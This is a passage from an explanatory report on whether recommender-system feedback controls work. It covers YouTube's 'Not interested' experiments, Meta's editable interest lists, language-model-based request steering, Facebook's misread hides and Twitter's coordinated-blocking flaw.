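They also compared recommendations made within a week of the rejection, within four weeks, and later. Bad recommendations became rarer over time overall, but the advantage of the real signals over the placebo didn't change significantly. A person who presses a button and sees fewer such videos a month later may therefore be crediting the button with a decline that would have happened anyway.

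Even if unwanted recommendations decline on average, a user can still get a lot of them. On 8 December 2021 one volunteer rejected a medical story about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week, and the extension removed it from the watch history. Over the next three months YouTube recommended the grandmother's story again, along with dozens of others with nearly the same title, about people who had swallowed glowsticks, silica gel or a litre of soy sauce.

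### A button that people can see

The researchers used the sixth group to test whether people give more feedback when it is easier. The added button took one click, while YouTube's own controls took at least two from a recommendation. People with the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, counting both the new button and YouTube's own controls. People without it gave about 37. This difference wasn't statistically significant, because feedback varied enormously from person to person. When the researchers left out everyone who gave feedback more than 50 times, the figures were 50 and 23, and the difference was strongly significant.

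Excluding people by how much feedback they gave is risky, because the button itself may have pushed some of them over the limit, so the remaining groups are no longer strictly comparable. Here the exclusions would tend to remove keen users from the group with the button, which would make the effect look smaller. The ratio is about 2.2 to 1 with or without them, so the button probably did roughly double the feedback from these volunteers. But the volunteers were unusually vocal. Even without the button, they gave feedback on nearly 4 videos in 100, far more than most of the Kuaishou users whose presses De Toni and colleagues counted. The button didn't significantly change how much people watched, which should reassure a company that fears it would get in the way.

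YouTube has since made it harder to give negative feedback on short videos by removing the dislike button from Shorts, as Oberoi (2026) notes in *YouTube's war on the Dislike button appears to be far from over*. The same article reported in October that YouTube was also hiding the button in a menu on longer videos. Schenck (2026) corrected this two days later in *Put down your pitchforks*, reporting that Google had confirmed the button moves only on videos the user has uploaded herself. The 2022 result for dislikes may still be a reasonable guide to longer videos, but it can't be applied to Shorts.

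### What the volunteers said

People installing the extension could also fill in a survey about a time they had tried to control their recommendations. Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* analyses 2,757 responses. Among those that mentioned using YouTube's controls, 39.3% reported no change, 27.6% reported a change and 23.0% reported mixed experiences. These people had chosen to install a tool for reporting regrettable recommendations, and the researchers assume that many already had complaints, so the percentages don't apply to YouTube users in general.

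Whether people say their recommendations changed depends on what they hoped for. One respondent, who had been rejecting videos about music theory, estimated that they had fallen from half of her home page to about a sixth. That two-thirds reduction is larger than any control achieved in the experiment, but she said only that her recommendations "did sort of change", because the videos hadn't gone.

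Of the respondents with mixed experiences, 23.7% said that unwanted videos gradually returned after an initial improvement. This is compatible with the experiment's finding that bad recommendations became rarer over time, because the experiment measured an average rate, which can fall while some people's feeds get worse. People may also remember each return of an unwanted video more vividly than the days without one. Some respondents blamed themselves for clicking on clickbait.

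Every control had some effect in the experiment, so the web summary overstates the result by adding "They're right" to its report that people feel the controls don't change their recommendations at all.

The survey also includes real cases of the behaviour that Li and colleagues illustrated with Ariela. Respondents mentioned avoiding or ignoring videos 224 times, and not all of those videos were unwanted. One person avoided "subjects that I found interesting" because YouTube was giving them too much emphasis. Another avoided a video for fear it would lead to politically extreme recommendations.

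Others tried to keep their viewing out of the record. One interviewee used to log out to watch Super Bowl commercials and then log back in. There were 73 mentions of creating a separate account for certain videos and 43 of private browsing. These workarounds keep videos watched out of passing curiosity from skewing recommendations, but they take far more effort than pressing a button.

### YouTube's reply

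YouTube objected to the standard the researchers used to judge its controls. Its spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", since doing so could create echo chambers, according to Gizmodo's *YouTube’s Algorithm Reportedly Doesn’t Care if You ‘Thumbs Down’ Videos*. She also complained that the report ignored how YouTube's systems work. Mezha.Media, drawing on a report in The Verge, says she explained that of the two main buttons, "Not interested" removes a particular video and "Don't recommend channel" stops recommendations from a channel.

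She has a point about the standard. Someone who rejects a video listing frightening film endings may still want to see other horror videos, yet the experiment would count a video listing frightening opening scenes as a bad recommendation. Mozilla concedes that one button press perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic, and that what a person watches afterwards may justify recommending similar videos.

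The reply is less convincing as a description of the buttons. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, "Not interested" plainly affected more than the single video. Hernandez also told Android Central, for *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, that viewers can block a channel from their future recommendations. The experiment suggests that this works in most cases but not all.

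The worry about echo chambers is reasonable for political opinions, and Liu and colleagues share it. It barely applies to a person who is tired of war footage, horror clips or videos about an illness. YouTube could offer a real block for those topics without cutting anyone off from opposing views.

Part of the dispute is about what the labels lead people to expect. Mozilla recommends wording that describes the result, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic", and a way to exclude topics and keywords. A button meant to hide one video could be labelled as doing only that. More specific feedback also seems practical. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta whose controls include a choice of subtopics and styles, and reports that it improved relevance and user sentiment in live tests.

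### How the same button can prevent 11% or 88%

The biggest difference between the two YouTube studies is probably the number of presses. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each in up to seven months, on any subject they disliked. The audit's accounts pressed "Not interested" up to 40 times on one topic within a few hours. Their history with the topic also began that same day, whereas a volunteer might have been watching similar videos for years.

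Small effects add up quickly if each press removes a share of what is left. If that share is 11%, then 18 presses remove

$$1-0.89^{18}\approx 0.88$$

or 88% of the topic. Neither study measured how the effect of one press combines with the next, so this shows only that the two figures are compatible.

Which button removes more videos can also depend on the number of presses. Suppose YouTube recommends 100 illness videos a month to the woman who has had enough of them, 40 from one busy channel and one each from 60 others. Suppose also that each press of "Not interested" removes 10% of the illness videos that remain, while each press of "Don't recommend channel" removes only one channel, starting with the busy one.

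| Button | Illness videos left after 1 press | After 20 presses |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 90 | 12 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 60 | 41 |

After one press the channel button is well ahead, and after 20 it is far behind, although neither button has changed. The example is too simple, because the real channel button also reduces similar videos from other channels. But it fits the finding that the channel button's figure is nearly the same in both studies (43% and 49%), while the figure for "Not interested" is eight times as high in the audit. It also fits people's own experience, since their ratings in the survey by Liu and colleagues put the controls in nearly the same order as the experiment did.

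The studies also looked at different parts of the site. The audit's 88% reduction applies to the home page, while the reduction beside a playing video on the topic was only 9%. Mozilla's overall figures combine the two places. If half of a person's recommendations appear beside videos, and the topic is equally common in both places, the audit's results average to a reduction of just under half. Combining the two places can't be the main explanation, though, because the experiment found only a slight difference between them.

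The two studies also measured different things. The audit measured a broad topic's share of the home page, while the experiment measured whether each later recommendation resembled a single video, which might have been clickbait with no clear topic. Pressing a button could shrink a broad topic's share but leave the videos most similar to that particular video in place, or the reverse.

Volunteers could also keep watching the kind of video they had rejected, and guilty pleasures and accidental clicks come up in the survey. In the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, renewed viewing brought a rejected topic back in some runs. Liu and colleagues list such viewing as a possible confounder in the experiment. It shouldn't favour one group over another, since volunteers were assigned at random, but it can weaken the effect of every signal. That is a reason to prefer the experiment's figure when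 estimating what pressing a button does in ordinary life.

Their other concern is contamination between the groups. According to its privacy notice, Mozilla left YouTube's own buttons working, so people in the placebo group could still send a real "Not interested". This would reduce bad recommendations in the placebo group and make every signal look weaker by comparison. But it can account for only a small part of the gap. If one press prevented 88% of bad recommendations, people in the placebo group would have had to send a real signal for about 98% of the videos they rejected to bring the measured effect down to 11%.

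A user who presses "Not interested" once on a stray video and then carries on as usual should expect something closer to the 11%. The 88% is a better guide for someone who rejects every video on the topic that appears on her home page, refreshes, and repeats this without watching any of them. If most of the unwanted videos come from one channel, the fall from 0.4% to 0.1% is the relevant result, and pressing "Don't recommend channel" once is the obvious first step. The woman with the illness videos would do better to keep pressing "Not interested", because those videos come from many channels.

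## Company trials of interests that users can edit

Pressing "Not interested" on a video doesn't indicate whether the user objected to the subject, the creator or something else. Instagram and Facebook now also show users a list of their inferred interests, which they can correct. Someone who no longer wants videos about an illness could remove it from her list instead of rejecting the videos one by one. She could also add a subject she has never watched, which she can't do by reacting to the videos she is shown.

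Meta began a limited test of the feature, called "Your Algorithm", on Instagram in October 2025. In December it opened the feature to all American users of Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. Each interest comes with sample videos, so people can check what a label covers. Instagram extended the feature to its Feed and Explore pages in June 2026, according to a Ukrainian report, *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (Сизов, 2026).

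The most detailed evidence on whether such edits work comes from Meta. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind the Instagram list, parts of which have been running for more than a year.

### How an interest gets onto the list

A language model reads a condensed record of someone's recent activity and proposes labels for their interests, such as "reality TV". A plausible label may have little evidence to support it, so the system checks each one against the person's history, a step that Guo and colleagues call grounding. It looks for posts that are about the labeled subject or that are popular with people who engage with that subject. The system keeps a label only if at least three posts support it, and treats two labels as duplicates if the same posts support both. It then displays the top-ranked labels.

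A user can add an interest even if nothing in her history suggests it. The system stores her additions and removals separately from the model's guesses, and they take precedence until she changes them. An inferred interest can expire when the activity behind it gets old, but an interest she removed should stay off the list however many videos on that topic she watches. Her edits control the list but don't necessarily change what the feed recommends.

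Any system that updates a written profile needs some protection of this kind. Guo and colleagues mention RECAP, a 2026 system for short-video apps that revises its description of each user as behaviour changes. Without a separate record of the user's edits, a revision could restore an interest the user had rejected.

### How accurate the list is

Meta had 393 users review their lists, and they rated about 88.5% of the 7,261 interests accurate. The average person reviewed about 18 interests and rejected two.

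Of the rejected interests, 41% reflected content that people had viewed without being personally interested in it, and another 29% were passing interests. In most of these cases, people had probably watched the content, but it didn't reflect a lasting personal interest. Grounding can't catch such errors, because someone who spent two weeks viewing posts about an illness out of worry would easily have three posts that support an interest in it.

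The 88.5% is hard to judge without a comparison, because a broad label such as "food" suits almost anyone. In the study of news readers described earlier, the list of another reader chosen at random included a person's most-read category more than half the time. If Meta had shown some people a stranger's list, it could have measured how much of the 88.5% depended on knowing the individual.

The figure also doesn't account for interests missing from the list. In a separate test, users confirmed proposed interests and added missing ones, and the team scored several models against the resulting lists. About 81% of the first ten interests from Meta's specialised model were correct, but they covered only 29% of the interests on users' lists. These figures imply that a typical person had around 28 interests, so even ten correct guesses would have covered little more than a third of them.

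Grounding makes the list more accurate partly by making it shorter. Requiring three supporting posts raised the share of correct interests from 69.9% to 77.4%, but it cut the share of interests kept from a reference list, which a language model wrote for this test, from 46.2% to 28.7%. Users can add missing interests, but the displayed list is only part of the one the recommender uses, and they may not think to object to an interest they can't see.

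### From an added interest to a video

Suppose a woman who has never watched a painting video adds "painting" to her list. The ordinary recommender has no evidence that she would enjoy one, so it might fetch none, and would probably rank them low if it did. CLEAR intervenes at several points between her edit and the next screen:

1. Dedicated retrieval fetches painting videos. It searches by the words of the label and by rewrites of it that suit her profile, and looks for videos whose content is similar. If she had some history with painting, it could also start from the posts she had engaged with. A scoring model discards candidates that are off topic.
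2. Ranking temporarily boosts the painting videos, so that they can compete before she has reacted to any.
3. The system can reserve a few of the top places in the feed for videos that match a recent request.
4. A counter tracks how many painting videos she has seen lately. If there have been many, the system promotes fewer, and if there have been few, it fetches more.

Her reactions to these videos then enter her ordinary history, and the recommender may start to find painting videos for her without special help. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that Facebook also gives new interests extra weight for a limited period.

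Instagram showed the average user at least one matching video for 79.6% of their new interests on the day they added them. This figure covers only users who went on to watch more than ten videos that day. By a stricter measure, matching videos made up at least 5% of recommendations for 82.6% of eligible users with a declared interest.

Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, because people often name things they already watch. Guo and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning users to versions of the system with more and more parts switched off.

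| Part switched off, in this order | Further loss in same-day matches |
|---|---|
| Ranking boosts for added interests | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved top places | 11.1 points |
| Filters for removed interests | No measurable change |
| Dedicated retrieval | 13.7 points |
| All of them together | 33.5 points |

Subtracting 33.5 from 79.6 suggests that roughly 46% of new interests would have received a match without this system. This estimate is approximate because the experiment defined a match slightly more narrowly. Still, the 33.5 points are a better measure of the control's effect than the 79.6%.

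The loss from each part depends on the order in which the team switched the parts off. Dedicated retrieval went last, when there were no boosts or reserved places left to promote the videos it fetched. The loss might well have been larger if the team had switched it off first, because the other two parts would have had fewer painting videos to promote.

Meta's software also determines what counts as a match. To check those matches, the team had a separate AI model watch samples of about 8,000 videos paired with the interests they were supposed to match. The model rated 87.2% of impressions (times a user was shown one of these videos) as on topic. If each interest had received only one video, and one in eight of those was off topic, the 79.6% would fall to about 69%. It would fall less if each interest had received several videos.

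The limits on repetition are meant to stop a recommender that boosts painting videos from filling the feed with them. Counting recent exposure to each interest in real time, and adjusting the limits, reduced a measure called "flooding days" by 15.4% compared with daily counts. Guo and colleagues don't say how many matching videos count as flooding, or how common it was.

Interests that users add can also stop appearing in the feed while remaining on the list. Under an older rule, Instagram stopped fetching videos for an interest once the interest reached a certain age. A newer rule favours interests the user hasn't seen lately. Switching to it led to an 8.3% increase in the share of active interests with a matching video watched for at least three seconds, and a 2.4% increase in the number of days on which users saw anything for a declared interest.

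### Removing an interest

When a user removes reality TV from their interests, the existing filter drops videos from the groups that the system associates with it. A video about reality TV that belongs to another group can presumably get through. Guo and colleagues therefore tested an extra step that lowers the rank of ordinary recommendations resembling the removed interest. They randomly assigned users to have this step or not. The table shows how much the step reduced the share of removed interests that still appeared in users' recommendations.

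| Time after removal | Reduction in reappearing interests, compared with the filter alone |
|---|---|
| Same day | 11.8% |
| 7 days | 21.8% |
| 14 days | 15.3% |
| 28 days | 24.0% |

All four reductions are relative, and the paper doesn't give the starting rates. If 60% of removed interests reappeared on the same day with the filter alone, the extra step would lower that to about 53%, and most people would still think the control had failed. If 10% reappeared, the rate would fall to about 9%, but few people would have had much to complain about even without the extra step. Meta must have the rates, since it needs them to calculate the reductions, so it could easily show which example is closer.

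The experiment shows that some content on removed topics still gets through, because otherwise there would be nothing to reduce. The record that someone doesn't want reality TV is permanent, but its effect depends on how well the software recognises reality TV. This failure differs from the relapses in the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, where accounts had started watching a rejected topic again. Guo and colleagues don't separate people who kept watching the removed topic from people who avoided it, so their figures can't show whether watching a topic again weakens its removal.

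### Liked more, watched less

Instagram users who had declared at least one interest responded in conflicting ways to videos that matched their interests. They liked 11.55% of matching recommendations and 9.90% of the others. They also used "Interested" types of control 6.4 times for every use of a "Not interested" type on matching videos, compared with about 3 times on other videos. But they skipped matching videos within three seconds more often, by 1.6 percentage points, and watched them for 10% less time on average.

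A company would expand the feature if it went by likes but might shut it down if it went by viewing time. Which measure should count for more depends on why the two results differ.

Off-topic matches could explain the skips. About 12.8% of the sampled matches were off topic, and if people skipped those videos 12.5 percentage points more often than others, that alone would produce the 1.6-point difference. In that case, the fix would be better matching, and the skips would not be evidence against the interests themselves.

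People may also have named interests that they admire more than they enjoy. Someone who asks for painting lessons, then presses like on them but watches little, may be expressing what Kleinberg and colleagues regard as her considered preference, or she may just be using likes to get more lessons. The surveys of TikTok users found that people sometimes press like to get more of a subject, whatever they think of the video. People who take the trouble to edit a list of interests seem especially likely to do this.

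The difference in likes may not even reflect a preference for the matching videos. Guo and colleagues compared groups of videos, not randomly assigned users, and people who name many interests contribute more of the matching views. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two users each watch 1,000 videos:

| | Matching videos | Other videos | Share liked, of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 50 | 950 | 5% |
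| Second user | 200 | 800 | 15% |
| Like rate for both together | 13% | 9.6% | |

Neither user likes matching videos more than other videos, but the combined figures make it look as if they do. The same problem could create or hide differences in skipping and viewing time. Comparing matching videos with other videos for each user separately would remove the problem.

Meta also compared the matching recommendations with videos that people watched from Instagram's search results. The matching recommendations did better on every measure, with nearly twice as many likes, fewer skips and 26% more viewing time. But people often scan search results for one particular thing, so a short view means something different there.

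A sensible recommender could use each signal for a different decision. The declaration should determine whether the woman gets painting videos, because she has said she wants them and a skip can have many causes. Her skips and viewing time can help choose which ones, perhaps short demonstrations instead of hour-long lessons. If she skips nearly all of them for weeks, regardless of who made them, the system could ask whether she wants to keep the interest. CLEAR partly works this way, since it keeps the declared interest on record and fetches more videos when she hasn't seen any for a while. However, her skips also enter the ordinary recommender, which may learn to rank painting lower once the temporary boost ends.

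Meta could test this directly by showing randomly chosen users more or fewer videos on the interests they declared, then asking a month later which subjects they wanted to keep. The paper doesn't report whether users thought their feed improved after an edit, or what share of users edit their lists.

### Asking in words

A list entry can express "painting", but not "films with the mood of *Her* that aren't about AI". That request is one of the examples in a paper by a mostly academic team, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*. Their method adds one more term to the usual ranking score:

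$$S(u,i,r)=S_{\text{base}}(u,i)+w\,v(u,i,r)$$

Here $S_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary score of item $i$ for user $u$, $r$ is the written request, and $v$ is the user's estimated satisfaction with the item given that request. The weight $w$ sets how much the request counts.

Having a large language model judge every item for every request would be far too slow. Carroll and colleagues therefore had one judge 220,000 combinations of simulated requests and films in advance, then trained two smaller models to imitate it. One turns the user and request into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a film, and multiplying the two lists together gives an estimate of $v$. The film lists can be computed beforehand, so each new request needs only one run of the first model. This is fast enough to search a whole catalogue, whereas systems that only reorder the current feed are limited to the items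 already in it.

The team tested the method with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each user spent eight minutes looking for films using filters for genre and decade, and another eight using those filters plus written requests. They rated both versions on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
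| Sense of control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 (not a significant difference) |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% (not a significant difference) |

The gain in ease of expression is large, and recommending fewer films people had already seen is useful in itself. The gains in satisfaction and control are smaller and less certain. Participants could see which version had the new feature, and studies of fake sliders have found that a control can slightly raise satisfaction even when it does nothing useful. Carroll and colleagues say that the method didn't reduce engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a modest fall. They note that Letterboxd users tend to be film enthusiasts, who may be better than most at describing what they want.

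The team also simulated a user trying to turn one person's film recommendations into another's. After filters had brought the list closer to the target, adding written requests cut the remaining distance by about 30% to 45%. A language model wrote the requests and could compare its results with the target list each time, so the simulation measures how far the method can move a list when the user knows exactly which list she wants.

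Users may rarely be so certain of what they want. For *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed 12 users of Xiaohongshu and Douyin. All 12 found their feeds repetitive, and nine had wanted something different but couldn't say what. One said of the search box, "I literally don't know what to type". Xie and Qi, who work at Xiaohongshu, built an assistant that describes the feed to the user and offers a few directions to click on, such as less food or more travel. In a laboratory study with 28 people, participants explored 7.4 categories on average with the assistant, compared with 4.1 with a chat box that waited for them to start. The median participant typed nothing with the assistant and 73 characters in the chat box. Exploring more categories is a benefit only if people want variety, but the assistant was built to address complaints about repetitive feeds.

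Facebook's new feature combines a list with a chat box. In *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that it works in both the main feed and Reels, and that Facebook may ask a follow-up question after someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", so that the user can explain in her own words what she liked or disliked. This could fix the main weakness of the buttons if people bother to answer, since the woman could say that she is tired of posts about the illness but not of the friend who wrote them.

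### Whether a recommender obeys "no"

Users often ask in writing for something to be left out, and a weighted score handles such requests badly. Carroll and colleagues want to support requests such as "Never recommend me war movies". Suppose a war film has a base score of 0.9 and gets 0 for fitting the request, while a comedy has a base score of 0.3 and gets 1. If $w$ is 0.5, the war film ranks higher, by 0.9 to 0.8. If $w$ is 0.7, the comedy ranks higher, by 1.0 to 0.9, but a war film with a higher base score could still outrank it. Enforcing "never" requires a filter, and Carroll and colleagues mention cut-offs as an alternative to the sum.

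The software also has to recognise when a request is negative. The profile "loves comedy, hates horror" contains the word "horror", and a model that responds mainly to the subjects a text mentions could recommend more horror films. CTRL-Rec's list for the request about *Her* included *Once* and *Beginners* and nothing about AI, which is encouraging, but one example isn't enough to establish how often such requests work.

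Deleting a subject from a profile is an easier test of a recommender than stating a dislike, because the deletion doesn't tell the system that the person dislikes anything. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit written profiles of people's tastes in films, clothes and music. One edit removed every reference to a subject, and the other added a single mention of a new one. A controllable recommender should then recommend fewer items on the first subject and more on the second, and they report that theirs can be steered in this way.

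Their training method also makes dislikes hard to express. In its first stage, the model learns to predict what share of a person's history falls under each label, such as horror or comedy. A share can't go below zero, so the correct prediction for horror is zero both for someone who hates it and for someone who has never watched any.

Guo and colleagues class SteerEval, a 2026 framework for testing how well a written profile steers recommendations, as work on simulated edits. Simulations can cover far more edits than a study with people can, and the tester knows what each edit was supposed to do. But real requests are vaguer and often don't say how much less of something the person wants.

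CLEAR avoids part of the problem by converting the user's text into separate records marked as wanted or unwanted. The unwanted ones go to a filter, so the ranking model never has to process the word "not". The conversion could still mark something the user rejected as wanted, and Guo and colleagues give no figures for how often it is right. Showing users the resulting list, as "Your Algorithm" does for interests, at least gives them a chance to notice a mistake.

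Software also has to get the duration of a request right. A "Dear Algo" request on Threads lasts three days. In two of Meta's examples, reported by PPC Land, a user asks for more posts during a live basketball game and for fewer about a television series they haven't watched yet. Three days is more than enough for the game, but someone who takes three weeks to finish the series will have to ask again or risk seeing spoilers.

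### Resets and European law

A user who can't find the right interest to remove can reset the whole feed. Trattner points out that on Instagram she can still keep every account she follows, because reviewing and unfollowing them is optional. But a reset leaves no record of what she wanted to avoid, whereas if she removes one interest from a list like CLEAR's, the system records her objection and keeps her other interests. Trattner wants platforms to offer this kind of targeted correction and to tell people what they will see instead.

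European law doesn't yet give users a general right to reset their recommendations. Trattner summarises two relevant articles of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors their recommenders use and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users reach the choice directly. Article 38 requires only the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

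Article 38 gives the woman a feed that can't use her two weeks of reading, but she would also lose the recommendations based on interests she still has. Article 27 entitles her to an explanation of the controls. As Trattner describes it, Article 27 doesn't require a control to change the feed by any set amount or for any set time, so a company could accurately explain a button that has little effect and never improve it.

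The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend feedback with lasting effects and also complete and permanent resets of the feed. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms meet their legal duty to protect children. The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which may cover unfair personalisation, and Trattner would like it to extend such protections to adults.

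Trattner proposes that audits test whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed time, and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Outside researchers could run such a test on "Your Algorithm" with pairs of accounts that have the same history. They would remove an interest from both accounts, then open a few videos about it on only one. If the subject came back only on that account, the company would be treating the removal as evidence that later viewing can outweigh, whatever its list of interests showed. If it came back on both, the filter would be failing to recognise the subject. Counting the recommended videos on the subject would also give the absolute rate that Meta left out.

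## Cases in which feedback was misread or abused

In 2015 Facebook found that some people were hiding almost every post they saw, even posts they had liked or commented on. The company had been treating a hide as a sign of dislike, but these people were clearing away posts they had read, much as someone archives an email. Averages from audits and trials can easily miss this kind of mistake because it affects few users and comes from a habit that no test account has.

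### Hiding a post to mark it as read

Oremus (2016), in *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed*, reported that 5% of users did 85% of the hiding. The average user in that 5% therefore hid about 100 times as many posts as the average user outside it. Only a small subset of the 5%, the "superhiders", hid nearly everything. Neither Oremus nor Facebook engineers Tas and Wang (2015), in *A Better Understanding of “Hide”*, gave a figure for the superhiders. Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed because some people were using it like email* takes both percentages from Oremus, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

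Facebook gave every hide the same weight, no matter who made it. As a result, the superhiders saw fewer posts from their friends and the Pages they followed, and their hides distorted the data Facebook used to rank posts. Tas changed the code to identify these people and give their hides less weight. Facebook tested such changes in a simulation, then on employees, then on a small fraction of users. After release, it kept some users on the old version for weeks or months in case side effects appeared slowly.

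Tas and Wang warned the owners of Pages to expect more hides in their statistics, because people who hide everything would now see more posts and hide those too. Anyone judging the change by the number of hides would have concluded that it made feeds worse. The engineers said it helped these people see more of what interested them, but they gave no measurement, and Oremus could only presume that the superhiders were more satisfied.

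The rate at which a user hides posts she doesn't want, divided by the rate at which she hides posts she does want, gives the factor by which a hide raises the odds that a post was unwanted. This ratio is more useful than how often she hides posts overall, which is a poor guide to what her hides mean. The rates below are invented.

| User | Unwanted posts she hides | Wanted posts she hides | Effect of a hide on the odds |
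|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional hider | 2% | 0.05% | × 40 |
| Superhider | 96% | 94% | × 1.02 |
| Fussy user | 60% | 1% | × 60 |

A fussy user hides many posts, and her hides are the most informative of all. A rule that ignored anyone who hid more than a certain number of posts would ignore her along with the superhider. Facebook had a better clue, since superhiders also liked and commented on posts they hid, but neither account explains how the new code identified them. Even that clue can mislead, because someone can like a post and still want to see fewer of the same kind.

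### Long looks and angry faces

Facebook found other errors by paying people to explain their reactions. In the summer of 2014 it began bringing several hundred people in Knoxville, Tennessee, into an office every day. According to Oremus, they wrote a short paragraph about every story in their feeds. By late summer 2015 the company had replaced them with a representative sample of Americans who did the same work at home.

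Facebook used the panel to test whether the time someone spends on a story indicates that she likes it. It generally did, but people with slow internet connections could seem to linger over a story when they were waiting for it to load. A recommender that treated all viewing time as a sign of interest would have inferred interests they didn't have. The researchers also found that no fixed number of seconds separated liked stories from the rest, so they had to compare the time someone spent on a story with the time she spent on others in her feed. In June 2015 Facebook began to rank stories higher if users spent longer viewing them.

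Comparing a person's viewing times with one another corrects for slow reading and partly for a slow connection. It doesn't correct for shock, because people may stare at a frightening story longer than at anything else in the feed. Max Eulenstein, the product manager who tested the idea, raised this possibility, and Oremus doesn't describe a correction for it.

Before it set up the panel, Facebook had begun recording whether people liked a story before or after reading it. It learned that likes given before reading were much more weakly related to what people thought of the story than likes given afterwards. Since the same person could press the same button in both cases, Facebook could tell these likes apart only by the order of events.

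A recommender that counts every reaction as engagement, even an angry one, may promote a post that the user was objecting to. Facebook's internal research found that posts with many angry emoji reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and other low-quality material, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, an article about leaked company documents.

According to the same article, Facebook cut the scores of posts it considered harmful by 50% to 90% but set no upper limit on the score a post could build up. This defence was weak because a post with 20 times the score of its rivals would still have twice their score after a 90% cut.

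### Health worries that the feed treats as interest

A long look caused by anxiety is harder to correct for than one caused by a slow connection, because the person really is paying attention. *Algorithms of trauma*, a 2021 report by the Polish civil liberties organisation Panoptykon Foundation, studied what happened when a Facebook user tried to stop upsetting health content. It followed the adverts shown to that one user, who had a history of anxiety about health, according to Northeastern University's *Time to turn off Facebook's digital fire hose*.

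The user changed several settings, but according to EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, none of the changes seemed to affect how often the most problematic adverts appeared. Those adverts were about prenatal and infant health. Facebook may have predicted from the user's behaviour that they would respond to such adverts, and the settings may not have affected that prediction. Or the advertisers may have targeted a group that included the user, such as parents of young children. These two problems would need different fixes, and it isn't possible to tell which one occurred by counting the adverts.

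The study also had no comparison user with the same history who left the settings alone. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that health adverts rose from 10% to 12% of the total after the changes. Without the changes, they might have risen to 20%, perhaps because advertisers were spending more that month, so the settings would have reduced them considerably. But they might also have risen to 12% anyway.

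If a company claims that its settings let people stop distressing adverts, a single case like this, in which someone used the settings and still saw such adverts, shows that the claim doesn't always hold. But it can't show how often the settings fail, because researchers who look for a person with a problem will find one whether the settings fail 1% of users or 90%. EDRi's conclusion that the study shows social media users to be "helpless" therefore goes too far.

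Panoptykon Foundation's *Algorithms of trauma 2* (2023) concludes that Facebook's buttons for hiding unwanted content "do not work as they promise". Piotr Sapiezynski, who led the study, later helped audit TikTok. That audit used cloned accounts and found that "Not interested" did reduce recommendations on a topic. The two results are compatible because they concern different platforms.

EDRi wanted to fix such problems through legislation and used the 2021 study to argue that the Digital Services Act was a rare opportunity to do so. However, the act's rule on explaining recommenders, as Trattner describes it, does not require any control to have a minimum effect.

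Other people have described feeds that treated their efforts to recover as interest in what they were recovering from. In *Caught in the Algorithm*, published by the Canadian eating disorder charity NEDIC, a writer recalls beginning to work with a dietician on an eating disorder. Adverts and posts for cleanses, diets and "wellness" programmes then reached "a fever pitch". The writer thought that such material reaches women who interact with anything about food, exercise or body positivity. If so, the system was grouping subjects too broadly, because someone who reads about accepting her body may want to avoid diet plans.

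The writer also admits noticing the adverts much more than before. All such accounts call for this caution, because a person in treatment has good reason to notice every diet advert and no count from the previous month to compare. Still, the grouping problem is plausible. Kaplan and colleagues cite research showing that people who watch fitness content often also come across extreme dieting and body-shaming. A person who wants exercise videos without the dieting can't express that by watching or skipping whole videos that contain both.

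Searches made for a practical purpose can go wrong in the same way. A woman interviewed by Li and colleagues searched for exam centres and was shown posts about good-luck rituals. The app apparently treated her search as a sign of interest in exams generally, and she had to counter this with further searches.

The European Commission recommends that feedback from teenagers have lasting effects, but its recommendation doesn't measure how well existing buttons meet that standard. Kaplan and colleagues mention interview studies in which TikTok users said that "Not interested" failed to stop potentially damaging content. Testing this for fourteen-year-olds would require accounts registered at that age, or real teenagers' histories, and a comparison with similar accounts where the button wasn't pressed. Trattner cautions that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open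 the settings, and that proving a control works wouldn't prove that it improves anyone's mental health. Both cautions apply especially to young users.

### Coordinated blocks and reports on Twitter

In 2023 the developer Federico Andres Lois noticed in Twitter's newly published code that groups could deliberately use negative feedback to harm an account. If many users together unfollowed, muted, blocked or reported the same person, the system lowered that account's reputation across the whole site, according to Vumetric's *Welcome to open source, Elon. Your Twitter code just got a CVE* (2023). The system treated each of these actions as evidence of the account's quality as well as of the user's own taste.

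Lois considered the penalties practically impossible to overcome. SC Media's *Developer warns of potential vulnerability in revealed Twitter source code* quotes him describing the flaw as "coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse". The Mitre Corporation then assigned it the number CVE-2023-29218 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

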